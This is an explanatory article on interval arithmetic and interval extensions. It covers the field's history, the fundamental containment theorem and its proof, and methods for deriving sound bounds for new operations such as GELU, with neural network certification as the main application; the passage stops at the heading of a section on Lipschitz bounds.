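# Interval extensions: guaranteed bounds for new operations in interval analysis and neural network verification

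## Intervals, boxes and the problem of bounding a computation

Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Every quantity has a lower and an upper bound, and every operation uses the bounds on its inputs to compute bounds on its result, so the final bounds contain every answer the calculation could give. Numerical analysts developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, largely to track errors in computer arithmetic, and researchers now also use it to prove facts about neural networks. The method's building block is the interval extension, a rule that takes a range of inputs to a function and returns an interval containing every value the function can produce on that range.

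Interval analysis seeks bounds that are guaranteed to contain a computation's output when its inputs are not known exactly. For example, a measured length might be known only to lie between 1.78 and 1.80 metres.

### What testing misses

The obvious thing to try is running the computation on many inputs and noting the smallest and largest results. Consider the function

f(x) = 1 / (1 + 10¹⁰ · (x − 1/3)²)

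for x between 0 and 1, and suppose that a design works only if f stays below 0.5. A tester evaluates f at the 1,001 points 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The point closest to 1/3 is 0.333, where f is about 0.0009, and every other point gives less. So all the tests come in more than five hundred times below the limit. Yet f(1/3) = 1. The function has a spike there, only 0.00002 wide at half its height, and the grid steps over it.

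A finer grid would find this spike, but raising the constant far enough above 10¹⁰ would hide it again. For any finite set of test points that excludes 1/3, a large enough constant brings every test result as close to zero as you like. Tests can refute a bound, but they can establish one only when combined with a limit on how fast the function changes between test points, and that limit is itself a claim about every x. Rump (2010), in a survey of rigorous computation, compares this to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Rump writes that nobody would seriously call the conjecture likely to be true because trillions of tests produced no counterexample. This slightly overstates mathematicians' reluctance to treat such tests as evidence, but the tests are indeed not a proof.

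An *interval* [l, u] is the set of real numbers from l to u, inclusive. A *box* is a list of intervals, one for each input, so with two inputs it is a rectangle. The *range* of a function on a box is the exact set of values the function takes there, and the *hull* of a set of numbers is the smallest interval containing it. The range of a continuous function on a box is an interval, so it equals its hull. If a function has jumps, its range can have gaps. For example, the sign function has the range {−1, 0, 1} on the interval [−2, 3], and the hull of that range is [−1, 1].

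A bound is *sound* if it contains every value that the real computation can produce. For the spike function on [0, 1], the bound [0, 1] is sound and [0, 0.001] is not. But [−50, 700] is also sound, so a useful bound has to be reasonably narrow as well.

### The four arithmetic rules

*Practical aspects of interval computation* (Moore, 1968) derives interval rules for arithmetic from basic facts about inequalities. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, then x + y lies between a + c and b + d. The other operations require slightly more care.

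| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] | [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7] |
| Subtraction | [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c] | [3.14, 3.15] − [2.71, 2.72] = [0.42, 0.44] |
| Multiplication | [a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)] | [−2, 3] · [4, 5] = [−10, 15] |
| Division, if [c, d] excludes 0 | [a, b] / [c, d] = [a, b] · [1/d, 1/c] | [1, 2] / [4, 5] = [0.2, 0.5] |

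In subtraction, the lower bound is the smallest x minus the largest y, and the upper bound is the largest x minus the smallest y. In Rump's example, shown in the table, if we know only that π lies in [3.14, 3.15] and e in [2.71, 2.72], the tightest interval we can conclude for π − e is [0.42, 0.44].

Interval multiplication uses all four products of endpoints because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. For [−2, 3] and [4, 5], the products are −8, −10, 12 and 15, so the lower bound comes from −2 · 5. Checking the endpoints is enough because, with y fixed, xy is a straight line in x, so its extremes are at the ends of the x interval. The same argument applies to y.

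Dividing by an interval means multiplying by its reciprocal. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of two numbers with the same sign, so 1/[4, 5] is [0.2, 0.25] and 1/[−4, −2] is [−0.5, −0.25]. The basic rules exclude division by an interval that contains zero, because no interval with finite ends can hold all the results. For example, as x runs over [−1, 2] with zero left out, 1/x takes every value up to −1 and every value from 0.5 upwards. Kulisch (2008), in *Complete Interval Arithmetic and its Implementation on the Computer*, works out what such a division could return instead, with results that are unbounded and sometimes come in two pieces.

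Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, define the sum, difference, product or quotient of two intervals as the set of all results that numbers from the two intervals can give. The endpoint formulas produce exactly this set for a single operation, so any overestimation in an interval calculation, apart from rounding, comes from combining operations.

### Computations as graphs

A longer calculation combines several such operations. We can draw it as a graph with one node for each input, constant and operation, and an arrow from each node to every operation that uses its result. The whole graph is a function. Kahan's *A more complete interval arithmetic* (1968) likewise describes an ideal, error-free computation as a mapping from a space of data points into a space of results.

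An ordinary run puts numbers at the input nodes and evaluates each operation in the graph after its inputs are available. An interval run follows the same order, but puts intervals at the input nodes and replaces each operation with its interval rule. For any numbers in the input intervals, the exact results lie inside the computed intervals.

Moore illustrates this with a chain of numbers that starts at I₀ = 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, and continues by the formula Iₙ = 1 − n · Iₙ₋₁. Suppose I₀ is available to two decimals only, so that it lies in [0.63, 0.64]. The rules give

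I₁ = 1 − [0.63, 0.64] = [0.36, 0.37]

I₂ = 1 − 2 · [0.36, 0.37] = [0.26, 0.28]

I₃ = 1 − 3 · [0.26, 0.28] = [0.16, 0.22]

and by I₇ the interval has swollen to [−39.6, 10.8]. The true I₇ is about 0.112. An ordinary calculation that starts from 0.63 arrives at 10.8 and gives no sign that anything is wrong. Here the width of the interval is real information. Step n multiplies the uncertainty by n, so an initial width of 0.01 grows by a factor of 1 · 2 · … · 7 = 5,040, and a starting value of 0.64 really does lead to −39.6.

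Running the recurrence backward, with Iₙ₋₁ = (1 − Iₙ)/n, shrinks the uncertainty under the same rules. From I₇ in [0.11, 0.12], Moore obtains an interval for I₀ only about 0.000002 wide. Both calculations are sound, and the user can see from the widths which one determines more digits of the answer.

The spike function is a chain of five operations: subtract 1/3, square, multiply by 10¹⁰, add 1, and take the reciprocal. For x in [0, 1], the subtraction gives [−1/3, 2/3]. The four rules don't cover squaring, so the obvious approach is to multiply this interval by itself. The result is [−2/9, 4/9], which includes negative numbers even though no square is negative, because the multiplication rule allows the two factors to take different values. After multiplying by 10¹⁰ and adding 1, the interval for the denominator runs from roughly −2.2 billion to 4.4 billion. It contains zero, so the division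 rule no longer applies.

A separate rule for squaring fixes this. It returns [0, 4/9], so the denominator lies between 1 and about 4.4 billion, and the reciprocal lies between about 2 · 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, which is the exact range. These bounds take one pass through five operations and include the spike that 1,001 tests missed.

### Neural networks and certification

A neural network is usually a very large computation graph of this kind. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes them through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then typically applies a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, x), to each sum. Training sets the weights, which are then constants in the graph. A network that classifies images outputs a score for each possible label and assigns the image the label with the highest score.

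Certification means proving that an output property holds for every input in a box. Typically, the box contains a photograph and every version of it in which each pixel's value has changed by at most some small amount, and the property is that the label stays the same. Testing is even less promising here than for the spike. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so trying just two values for each pixel would take about 10²³⁶ runs and still leave the values in between unchecked.

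A toy network shows what an interval run can do. Let the inputs lie in the box x₁ in [0.7, 0.9], x₂ in [0.1, 0.3], and let the scores for labels A and B be

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.4, 0.8], and taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, so A lies in [0.4, 0.8]. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so B lies in [0, 0.2]. Subtracting these intervals gives [0.2, 0.8] for A − B. The lower end is positive, which certifies label A for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

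The true range of A − B on this box is narrower, [0.4, 0.8]. The interval run loses precision because A and B depend on the same inputs and the subtraction rule ignores this. It could not have proved that A leads by at least 0.3, although this is true. A failed interval proof leaves the question open, and much of the work on interval methods goes into making such failures rarer.

### Where the method came from

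In antiquity, Archimedes bounded π from below and above using polygons inside and outside a circle. Reliable Computing's *Early Papers on Interval Computations* credits the Russian mathematician Vladimir Bradis with explicit rules for intervals of positive quantities in 1927. Young's *The algebra of many-valued quantities* (1931) presented a formal algebra of quantities that have many values at once. Paul Dwyer developed the case of closed intervals in 1951, and Mieczysław Warmus published formulas for interval calculation in 1956. Rump judges that the papers of Young, Dwyer and Warmus defined the operations but did not round the endpoints properly and offered no applications.

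The applications came from Tokyo and California. Teruo Sunaga finished his master's thesis, handwritten in Japanese, at the University of Tokyo on 29 February 1956. It already contained outwardly rounded bounds, the subdivision of intervals for sharper results, and methods for finding roots and solving differential equations. *Theory of an Interval Algebra and Its Application to Numerical Analysis* (Sunaga, 1958), an English summary, appeared in an obscure journal and attracted little notice.

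Ramon Moore worked at the aerospace company Lockheed. By his account, he had the idea in the spring of 1958. A report on implementing it on a computer was complete by January 1959, followed by a Stanford thesis in November 1962 and the book *Interval Analysis* in 1966 (Hansen, 2001, *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*).

Rump gives priority to Sunaga based on those dates. Anguelov and Markov (2018), in *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations*, add, citing a private communication, that Sunaga's paper reached Moore and his supervisor George Forsythe shortly after publication. If so, Sunaga's work could have influenced Moore's thesis, but this does not show that Moore got his original idea from it.

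Moore's book made interval analysis a field. In *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), a collection of memories by colleagues, Sergey Shary traces the Siberian school of interval research to a copy that the mathematician Nikolai Yanenko bought on a trip abroad in 1968. Kulisch recalls in the same collection that the Karlsruhe group, also inspired by the book, worked with the manufacturer to add downward rounding to the university's new computer, a hardware change that took three hours.

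Interval arithmetic has since been used for the numerical part of some well-known proofs. In 1999 Warwick Tucker used it to prove that the Lorenz attractor exists. The Lorenz equations are a simplified model of convection. Their computed solutions trace out a butterfly shape, and until Tucker's proof nobody had ruled out that this chaotic shape was an artefact of simulation. Thomas Hales used interval arithmetic in proving the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid arrangement grocers use to stack oranges. Both proofs needed bounds over whole continuous regions, which no number of sample points could have provided.

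An interval run needs a rule for every node of the graph, and a single node without one stops the whole run. The four arithmetic operations already have rules, and Alefeld and Mayer add rules for nine standard functions, including the sine, the exponential, the square and the square root. Real programs use many other operations. A network may contain a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and an engineering code may sort its data or look values up in a table. We therefore need to know what a rule for a new operation must satisfy and how to find one when nobody has written down an endpoint formula.

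## What an interval extension is and why extensions can be chained

A rule for a new operation has to satisfy only one condition. Write f for the operation, X for a box of inputs and F(X) for the interval that the rule returns. The rule F is an *interval extension* of f if, for every box X,

f(x) lies in F(X) for every point x in X.

The rule has to be sound on every box. IEEE (2015) defines interval extensions this way in a draft of IEEE 1788.1, the simplified version of its interval arithmetic standard, IEEE 1788. The definition sets no requirement at points where f has no value, such as −1 for the square root. The full standard became inactive in March 2026 because IEEE takes standards off its active list after ten years without a revision. The simplified version dates from 2017 and is still active.

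Many rules can satisfy this condition. For the sine, a rule that always returns [−1, 1] is an interval extension, and so is a rule that returns the exact range over the input box.

### Agreement on single points

Much of the literature starts from a different condition. The interval [x, x] contains just one number, so a sensible rule should return just one number for it:

F([x, x]) = [f(x), f(x)].

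Brucker and Stell's *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (2025) calls this the textbook definition of an interval extension. The constant rule for the sine does not meet this definition, because [−1, 1] is not a single number.

Point agreement alone does not guarantee that F bounds the range of f. For example, let F([a, b]) be the value of f at the midpoint of [a, b]. This rule agrees with f at every point, because the midpoint of [x, x] is x. But for f(x) = x², it maps [−1, 3] to the single value 1, when the true range is [0, 9].

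The textbook definition therefore needs a second property, *inclusion isotonicity*, also known as inclusion monotonicity. A rule is inclusion isotonic if a smaller box never gives an output that reaches outside the output for a larger one:

if X lies inside Y, then F(X) lies inside F(Y).

The midpoint rule lacks this property. For x² it returns 0.25 on [0, 1] and 1 on the larger interval [0, 2].

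A rule with both properties is sound. If x lies in X, then [x, x] lies inside X, so F([x, x]), which is f(x), lies inside F(X). The proof checker Isabelle has verified Brucker and Stell's version of this argument.

For the four arithmetic operations, Kulisch derives isotonicity and containment directly from the definition of A ∘ B as the set of all possible results. Isotonicity holds because enlarging A or B can only add results. Containment is the special case in which the smaller sets each contain one number.

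*On Different Definitions of Interval Extension* (Menshikov, 1994) compares four definitions that combine these conditions in different ways. Moore's 1966 book required both containment and point agreement. A 1981 book by Yuri Shokin required only containment. A 1986 book that Shokin co-wrote required only point agreement, so its definition guarantees bounds only when isotonicity is added. A 1987 German textbook required containment, isotonicity and a third condition, that the output can be made as narrow as you like by making the box narrow enough.

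Menshikov teaches the version that requires only containment, because the other versions add conditions that a computer can't always meet. A computer stores only finitely many numbers, and f(x) is rarely one of them. The exponential function at 1 equals e, which has infinitely many digits, so a program can at best return a narrow interval around it. That result is sound, but it violates point agreement. The condition on widths can also be impossible to meet, since it may require boxes narrower than the gap between neighbouring computer numbers.

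Soundness doesn't require isotonicity either. Suppose a rule for x² multiplies the interval by itself if it is narrower than 1, and otherwise returns the exact range. The rule gives [0, 1] for the interval [−1, 1], and [−0.16, 0.16] for the smaller interval [−0.4, 0.4]. Both answers are sound, although the smaller interval gets the worse lower bound. This can't make a proof wrong, but it is a nuisance for methods that cut a box into pieces to sharpen the bounds, because a piece can get a worse bound than the whole box.

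### Three meanings of "natural interval extension"

The common term "natural interval extension" has at least three incompatible meanings. The formula x · x on the interval [−1, 2] serves as an example.

In most textbooks, "interval extension" means evaluating a formula as written, with each operation replaced by its interval rule. For example, the rule for multiplication gives [−1, 2] · [−1, 2] = [−2, 4].

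In the draft of IEEE 1788.1, it means the hull of the range, which is [0, 4]. A note in the draft about the clash points out that expression evaluation depends on the formula, while the hull does not. John Pryce, the senior technical editor of IEEE 1788, suggested "range-hull extension" as a possible later name in an email that Ned Nedialkov (2015) quotes.

Brucker and Stell use the phrase in a third sense, for the interval between the values of f at the two endpoints. Here that is [1, 4], which leaves out every value between 0 and 1. This sense is the dangerous one because it gives unsound bounds when used as a general recipe. It does give the exact range for continuous functions that only rise or only fall, and Brucker and Stell prove its isotonicity for functions of the form cx + b, where it is harmless.

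Even the textbook definition of an interval extension leaves some details for the programmer to specify. Markus, a contributor to the IEEE working group's mailing list, quoted a 1984 definition by Helmut Ratschek and Jon Rokne as the clearest available. It replaces each occurrence of x with the interval X. Another member objected that this doesn't cover operators and constants. In x + 0.1, a program must also replace the plus sign with interval addition, and 0.1 with an interval that contains it, because ordinary binary floating-point numbers can't represent 0.1 exactly. Markus replied, correctly, that the definition works once someone has specified those details.

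### Formulas and functions

Expression evaluation depends on the formula because a function usually has many formulas. Here are three for the same function, evaluated for x in [0, 1]:

| Formula | Interval evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x · (1 − x) | [0, 1] · [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x − x² | [0, 1] − [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | 1/4 − [0, 1/4] | [0, 1/4] |

All three formulas give the same number in ordinary arithmetic. Their interval results are all sound, but only the last is the true range. So a function's expression evaluation is defined only once we choose a formula for it.

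*The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*, by van Emden and Moa, starts from the distinction between expressions and functions. An expression is a string of symbols in which a variable can occur once or several times. A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so variables don't occur in it. The central claim of interval arithmetic is that evaluating an expression on intervals encloses the range of the function that the expression computes. Van Emden and Moa argue that proving this claim first requires defining what it means for an expression to compute a function, and they found no satisfactory definition in the literature.

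They complain that Moore did not distinguish expressions from functions. Arnold Neumaier's 1990 book did, but it allowed every real number to appear as a constant, and most real numbers have no finite notation, so most of the resulting expressions would be infinitely long. Ratschek and Rokne referred readers to logic texts, which assume that every function has a value everywhere, which is not true of the square root. A 2001 book by Luc Jaulin and colleagues rightly treated an expression as a composition of functions, but the functions' outputs and inputs didn't match. If e₁ computes f₁ and e₂ computes f₂, we can't simply compose addition with f₁ and f₂, because addition takes a pair of numbers and each of these functions returns only one.

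The fix is to add a step that selects the inputs for each operation. For x · y + y · z, this step turns the inputs (x, y, z) into the pairs (x, y) and (y, z). We then multiply each pair and add the two products. Without this step, the two halves of the formula look identical, because each is the function that multiplies two numbers. The step shows that y is the second input of the first multiplication and the first input of the second.

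Filling the gap may make little difference in practice. The paper reports no wrong bound caused by the gap, and anyone who draws a computation as a graph has already filled it, since two arrows leaving the node y carry the same information as the extra step. The benefit is mostly a cleaner set of definitions, which apply to any sets, not only intervals.

A *set extension* of f is a rule F that accepts any set X of inputs and returns a set containing f(x) for every x in X at which f has a value. The *canonical* set extension returns exactly those values. An interval extension is a set extension restricted to boxes, with intervals as its results. A canonical interval extension returns exactly the range of f over the box, which is possible only if that range is an interval. The sign function has no canonical interval extension because its range can have gaps, so the tightest interval that an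 extension can return is the hull of the range.

Van Emden and Moa prove that if every operation has its canonical set extension and each variable occurs only once in an expression, evaluating the expression gives its exact range. This explains the third row of the table, where x occurs once. The theorem does not apply when a variable occurs more than once, though the result can still be exact.

### The fundamental theorem and its proof

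Everything so far concerns one rule at a time. What makes the method useful is that sound rules stay sound when we connect them, a result known as the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic:

*Take a computation graph with no loops, and give each operation in it any interval extension. Run the graph on a box of inputs. The output interval contains every value that the function computed by the graph takes on that box.*

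The introduction to the full standard (IEEE, 2015) credits the theorem to Moore and describes it as central to interval computation. Nathalie Revol, who chaired the working group, summarizes it as "Thou Shalt Not Lie" in the slides *IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic*.

The proof goes through the graph's nodes in the order they are evaluated. For any point x in the input box, we compare an ordinary run on x in exact arithmetic with an interval run on the box. We want to show that the ordinary value lies in the interval at every node.

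The claim holds at the input nodes because we chose x from the box, and at a constant as long as the constant's interval contains it. Now suppose the claim holds for the earlier nodes that supply the inputs to an operation φ. Their ordinary values u₁, …, uₖ then lie in their intervals U₁, …, Uₖ. Since the rule Φ for this operation is an interval extension, φ(u₁, …, uₖ) lies in Φ(U₁, …, Uₖ), so the claim holds at this node too. By induction, it holds at every node, including the output. Since x was an arbitrary point of the box, the output interval contains the whole range.

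For example, suppose x lies in [1, 2] and y lies in [0, 3], and we compute (x − y)² + x with three operations. The last column shows the values at a single point, x = 1.5 and y = 2.

| Node | Interval run | Ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| s = x − y | [1, 2] − [0, 3] = [−2, 2] | −0.5 |
| q = s² | [0, 4] | 0.25 |
| r = q + x | [0, 4] + [1, 2] = [1, 6] | 1.75 |

Each ordinary value lies in the interval beside it, and the same would be true for any other point in the box.

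The proof uses only containment. It doesn't require point agreement, isotonicity, or continuity of the operations, and it works however each rule was derived. IEEE's *Draft Standard For Interval Arithmetic* (2013) states the theorem for "any interval versions" of the operations, so one node can use an exact rule and the next a crude one. The theorem covers intermediate results as well as the final one, which helps when checking, for example, that a quantity stays positive before a program takes its logarithm.

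If the operations are continuous and have canonical interval extensions, then as a nested series of boxes shrinks to a point, the computed intervals also shrink to the value of f at that point. For x − x², the result on [0, 1] was [−1, 1], which is eight times as wide as the true range. On [0.49, 0.51], the result is [0.2299, 0.2699]. That is still much wider than the true range, [0.2499, 0.25], but the width has fallen from 2 to 0.04. Van Emden and Moa call this convergence result the fundamental theorem of interval *analysis*, but Brucker and Stell use that name for the containment result.

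### One obligation for each operation

The theorem lets people prove bounds one operation at a time. Whoever adds an operation only has to prove that, for every input box, the interval its rule returns contains the operation's range. They don't need to know which graphs will use the operation, and nobody has to redo the proofs for existing operations. A neural network may contain many millions of additions, multiplications and maxima, but it needs only one proof for each of these three types of operation.

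An interval extension must be correct for every input box, including boxes that contain values that never occur in an ordinary run. Such boxes can arise because a node receives the intervals that earlier rules have computed. Consider (x · x)² for x in [−1, 2]. The rule for the inner product returns [−2, 4], which includes negative numbers even though x · x is never negative. Suppose the outer squaring rule was written for nonnegative inputs and squares only the endpoints. It then returns [4, 16], which excludes the correct result of 1 at x = 1.

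Chaining interval extensions gives an interval extension of the whole chain, a point Menshikov stresses when recommending containment as the definition to teach. We can therefore treat any part of a graph as a single operation and give it a better rule of its own. For example, if x · (1 − x) turns up often, we can write one rule for the whole expression. This requires one more proof, that the rule contains the range, but for the input [0, 1] it tightens the bound from [0, 1] to [0, 1/4].

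The division of work also has a weakness, because one incorrect rule can make every bound computed from its result wrong. If the endpoint rule replaces the squaring rule in the three-node example, the node q gets the interval [4, 4], since both endpoints of [−2, 2] have the square 4. The addition rule, which is correct, then returns [5, 6] for r. A verification tool would conclude that r is always above 4.5, although the point in the table gives 1.75.

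The output [5, 6] looks like an improvement on [1, 6] because it is narrower. Tests of the endpoint rule could easily miss the fault, since the rule gives the exact answer on every interval without zero in its interior, such as [1, 3] or [−3, −1]. The bound on s is still valid because s comes before the bad rule. A later node might also happen to have a correct interval, for instance if it takes the sine and always returns [−1, 1]. But the induction fails at q, so from there on the theorem guarantees only what we can prove without relying on the interval for q.

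The theorem also applies only to the graph. The 2013 IEEE draft warns that to apply it to a program, we need a correspondence between the formal expression and what the program computes. If an engineer's graph leaves out a rescaling step that the software performs, the bounds are correct for the graph but may not hold for the software. The correspondence is harder to establish when a program's steps depend on the data, because different inputs can follow different graphs.

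### The same idea in program analysis

Computer scientists came to the same obligation through static analysis, which tries to establish facts about all possible runs of a program without running it on each input. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave a general theory of how to do this, and presented it as a unified approach to program analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated.

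The idea is to replace the set of states a program could be in by a simpler description of them. Write γ(d) for the set of all states that fit a description d. For each step T of the program, the analysis has an *abstract transformer* T′, which takes a description of the states before the step and returns a description of the states after it. The transformer is sound if

T(s) lies in γ(T′(d)) for every state s in γ(d).

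If the descriptions are boxes, γ(d) is the set of points in the box d, and soundness is exactly the containment condition for an interval extension. A description can also be something else, such as a record of only the signs of the variables. In that case, a sound transformer for multiplication can return "positive" for two negative numbers, but a sound transformer for addition has to return "any sign" for a positive and a negative number. Sound transformers can be chained by the same induction as interval extensions. The 1977 theory also covers loops, including cases where simply repeating the analysis would never finish.

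Much of the research on verifying neural networks uses this vocabulary, so a paper in that field may prove that an abstract transformer is sound where a numerical analyst would prove that a function is an interval extension. For boxes, the two proofs are the same. The more general theory is useful when boxes are too crude, because it allows richer descriptions, such as linear bounds, which record how a quantity depends on the inputs. A tool can switch from one kind of description to another partway through a network, provided that the new description covers every state that the old one allowed.

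## How to derive bounds for a new operation

When a computation contains an operation with no interval rule, someone has to derive a rule and prove it sound on every box. Seven methods cover most cases. They range from rewriting a formula to proving that an equation has a solution.

The rule does not have to give the tightest possible bounds. Finding the tightest extension is NP-hard even for polynomials in several variables, as *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) points out, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A reasonable extension is enough for most computer-assisted proofs.

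The Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, is a useful test case. It is an activation function, applied to each sum in a layer, and many language models use it:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most x. GELU is close to 0 for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. In between, it dips to about −0.170 near x = −0.752.

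### Rewriting the operation

If we can write the operation as a formula using operations that already have rules, evaluating the formula with those rules gives an interval extension by the fundamental theorem. We only have to prove that the formula equals the operation at every input.

Suppose we already have a rule for Φ. On [−2, 0], Φ rises from about 0.0228 to 0.5, so

GELU([−2, 0]) lies in [−2, 0] · [0.0228, 0.5] = [−1, 0].

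This interval is sound but almost six times as wide as the true range. Its lower bound is the product of x = −2 and Φ(0), which uses two different values of x even though both factors depend on the same x. This is called the dependency problem.

The formula has to match what the program really computes. Many programs replace GELU by

0.5 · x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³))),

which is also the version that *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) analyses. On a plot the two curves look identical. But the exact function has a minimum of about −0.16997, and the approximation reaches about −0.17004. A rule that uses −0.17 as the lowest possible value is therefore sound for the first and unsound for the second.

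### Monotone functions

For a function that never decreases, the rule is

F([l, u]) = [f(l), f(u)],

and for a function that never increases, it is [f(u), f(l)]. The proof is one line: if l ≤ x ≤ u, then f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). The result is also as tight as possible, because f takes both values. The work lies in proving that f keeps one direction on every interval to which we apply the rule.

If a function is monotone, its values at the ends of the input interval give its bounds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses this rule for addition, minimum and maximum, and for common activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. The function only needs to be monotone on the interval in question. For example, the sine is decreasing between 2.1 and 2.2, so its values at the two ends give the bound [0.808, 0.864] (Keiper, 1993).

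Interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes boxes through a network layer by layer, works with any activation that has a sound interval rule. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) describes IBP as limited to monotonic activations, but that limit comes from the endpoint rule.

### Functions with turning points

Many functions change direction only a few times. If such a function f is continuous, we can cut the interval [l, u] at each turning point. On each piece f is monotone, so its values lie between those at the ends of the piece. We therefore evaluate f at l, at u and at every turning point between them, and return the smallest and largest results. We must still prove that the list of turning points is complete.

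The function x² has one turning point, at 0. On [−1, 2], it equals 1 and 4 at the endpoints and 0 at the turning point, so its range is [0, 4].

The sine has infinitely many turning points, but they repeat with period 2π. Its peaks are at π/2 + 2πk and its troughs at 3π/2 + 2πk, for every whole number k. To bound the sine on [l, u]:

1. Find the first peak at or after l. If it is no greater than u, the upper bound is 1. Otherwise it is the larger of sin l and sin u.
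2. Find the first trough at or after l. If it is no greater than u, the lower bound is −1. Otherwise it is the smaller of sin l and sin u.

On the interval [20, 22], the sine is about 0.913 at the left endpoint and −0.009 at the right. The interval contains a peak at π/2 + 6π, about 20.42, but no trough, because the first trough after 20 is at about 23.56. So the sine lies in [−0.009, 1].

Althoff and Grebenyuk, in *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016*, get the same bounds with a different method. They return [−1, 1] for any interval at least 2π wide. For narrower intervals, they reduce both endpoints modulo 2π and distinguish twelve cases by which monotone stretch each endpoint falls in and whether the interval wraps around. They found no textbook that listed all the cases, which is a good reason to prefer the version with two checks.

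A program also has to decide whether a turning point such as π/2 lies in the interval, although it can't store π exactly. *A Practical Approach to Interval Refinement for math.h/cmath Functions* (2016) develops algorithms for recognizing these points. If a program still can't decide, it should count the turning point as inside, which keeps the bound sound but can make it wider than necessary.

### GELU in three ways

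To apply the turning-point rule to GELU, we need all the places where its slope is zero. Write φ for the normal density, the familiar bell curve, which is also the derivative of Φ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the slope g and the slope's own derivative:

g(x) = Φ(x) + x · φ(x)

g′(x) = φ(x) · (2 − x²)

Since φ is always positive, g falls up to −√2, rises from −√2 to √2, and falls again after that. We can now go through the three stretches:

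- Far to the left, g is close to 0. It falls from there until −√2, so it is negative all the way, and reaches about −0.129.
- Between −√2 and √2, it rises from −0.129 to 1.129, so it crosses zero exactly once.
- Beyond √2, it falls towards 1 without reaching it, so it stays positive.

GELU therefore has exactly one turning point, a minimum near x = −0.7518, which we find by solving g(x) = 0 numerically. We can now compare three rules on [−2, 0].

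| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting as x · Φ(x) | about [−1, 0] | sound but loose |
| Endpoints alone | about [−0.046, 0] | wrong |
| Endpoints and turning point | about [−0.170, 0] | exact up to rounding |

The endpoint result is the narrowest of the three, and it leaves out most of the true range. At least one published rule for GELU has the same error.

A program can't store the turning point exactly, but two numbers on either side of it are enough. The slope is negative at −0.752 and positive at −0.751, so the turning point lies between them. If u ≤ −0.752, the function is decreasing on the interval, and if l ≥ −0.751, it is increasing. In every other case, −0.17 is a sound lower bound, and the larger endpoint value is the upper bound.

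### Several arguments

If f increases in x and decreases in y, each bound comes from one corner of the box:

F = [f(lowest x, highest y), f(highest x, lowest y)].

We can prove this by moving one argument at a time. Lowering x to its smallest value can't raise f, and then raising y to its largest value can't raise it either. This requires the direction of monotonicity in each argument to be the same for all values of the others in the box. Multiplication fails this condition when one factor can change sign, so its rule needs all four corners.

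For positive a and b, the share a/(a + b), a type of ratio that also appears in softmax, increases in a and decreases in b. For a in [1, 2] and b in [3, 5], the rule gives [1/6, 2/5], or about [0.166, 0.4]. Evaluating the expression in interval arithmetic gives [1, 2]/[4, 7], or about [0.142, 0.5].

Some functions increase through one occurrence of a variable and decrease through another. For these, we can look for a *decomposition function* d(x, y) that increases in x, decreases in y, and equals f(x) when both arguments are x. Then

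F([l, u]) = [d(l, u), d(u, l)],

since d(l, u) ≤ d(x, x) ≤ d(u, l) for every x in [l, u]. For x − x² on [0, 1], one choice is d(x, y) = x − y². It gives [−1, 1], no better than expression evaluation, so the choice of d matters. Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, note that a decomposition function exists for every locally Lipschitz map, meaning roughly one whose slopes stay bounded near each point. Finding a formula for it is hard in general.

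### Finding the direction by interval arithmetic

When we don't know whether a function is monotone on a box, we can evaluate its partial derivatives over the box using interval arithmetic. If the interval for a derivative contains no negative numbers, the function never decreases in that variable on the box. We have to prove that the derivative formula is right and that its interval rule is sound.

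*Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) uses the example

f = −x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − 3x₃

with x₁ in [6, 8], x₂ in [2, 4] and x₃ in [7, 15]. Expression evaluation gives [−83, 35]. The three derivatives are

- for x₁: −2x₁ + x₂, in [−14, −8], so f decreases;
- for x₂: x₁ + x₃, in [13, 23], so f increases;
- for x₃: x₂ − 3, in [−1, 1], so the direction is unknown.

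For the lower bound we can now fix x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 2, leaving x₃ as an interval. For the upper bound we fix x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4. The result is [−79, 27].

Repeating the derivative check after fixing variables tightens the bounds further. With x₂ = 2, the derivative with respect to x₃ is −1, so the lower bound occurs at x₃ = 15 and is −63. With x₂ = 4, the derivative is +1, and the upper bound is 3. Here [−63, 3] is the exact range. The recursive version does not always give the exact range, but its bounds are never looser than those from a single pass.

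The same approach works for a whole network. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) uses interval rules for an activation and its derivative to compute an interval matrix that contains the network's derivatives at every point of a box.

### Lipschitz bounds

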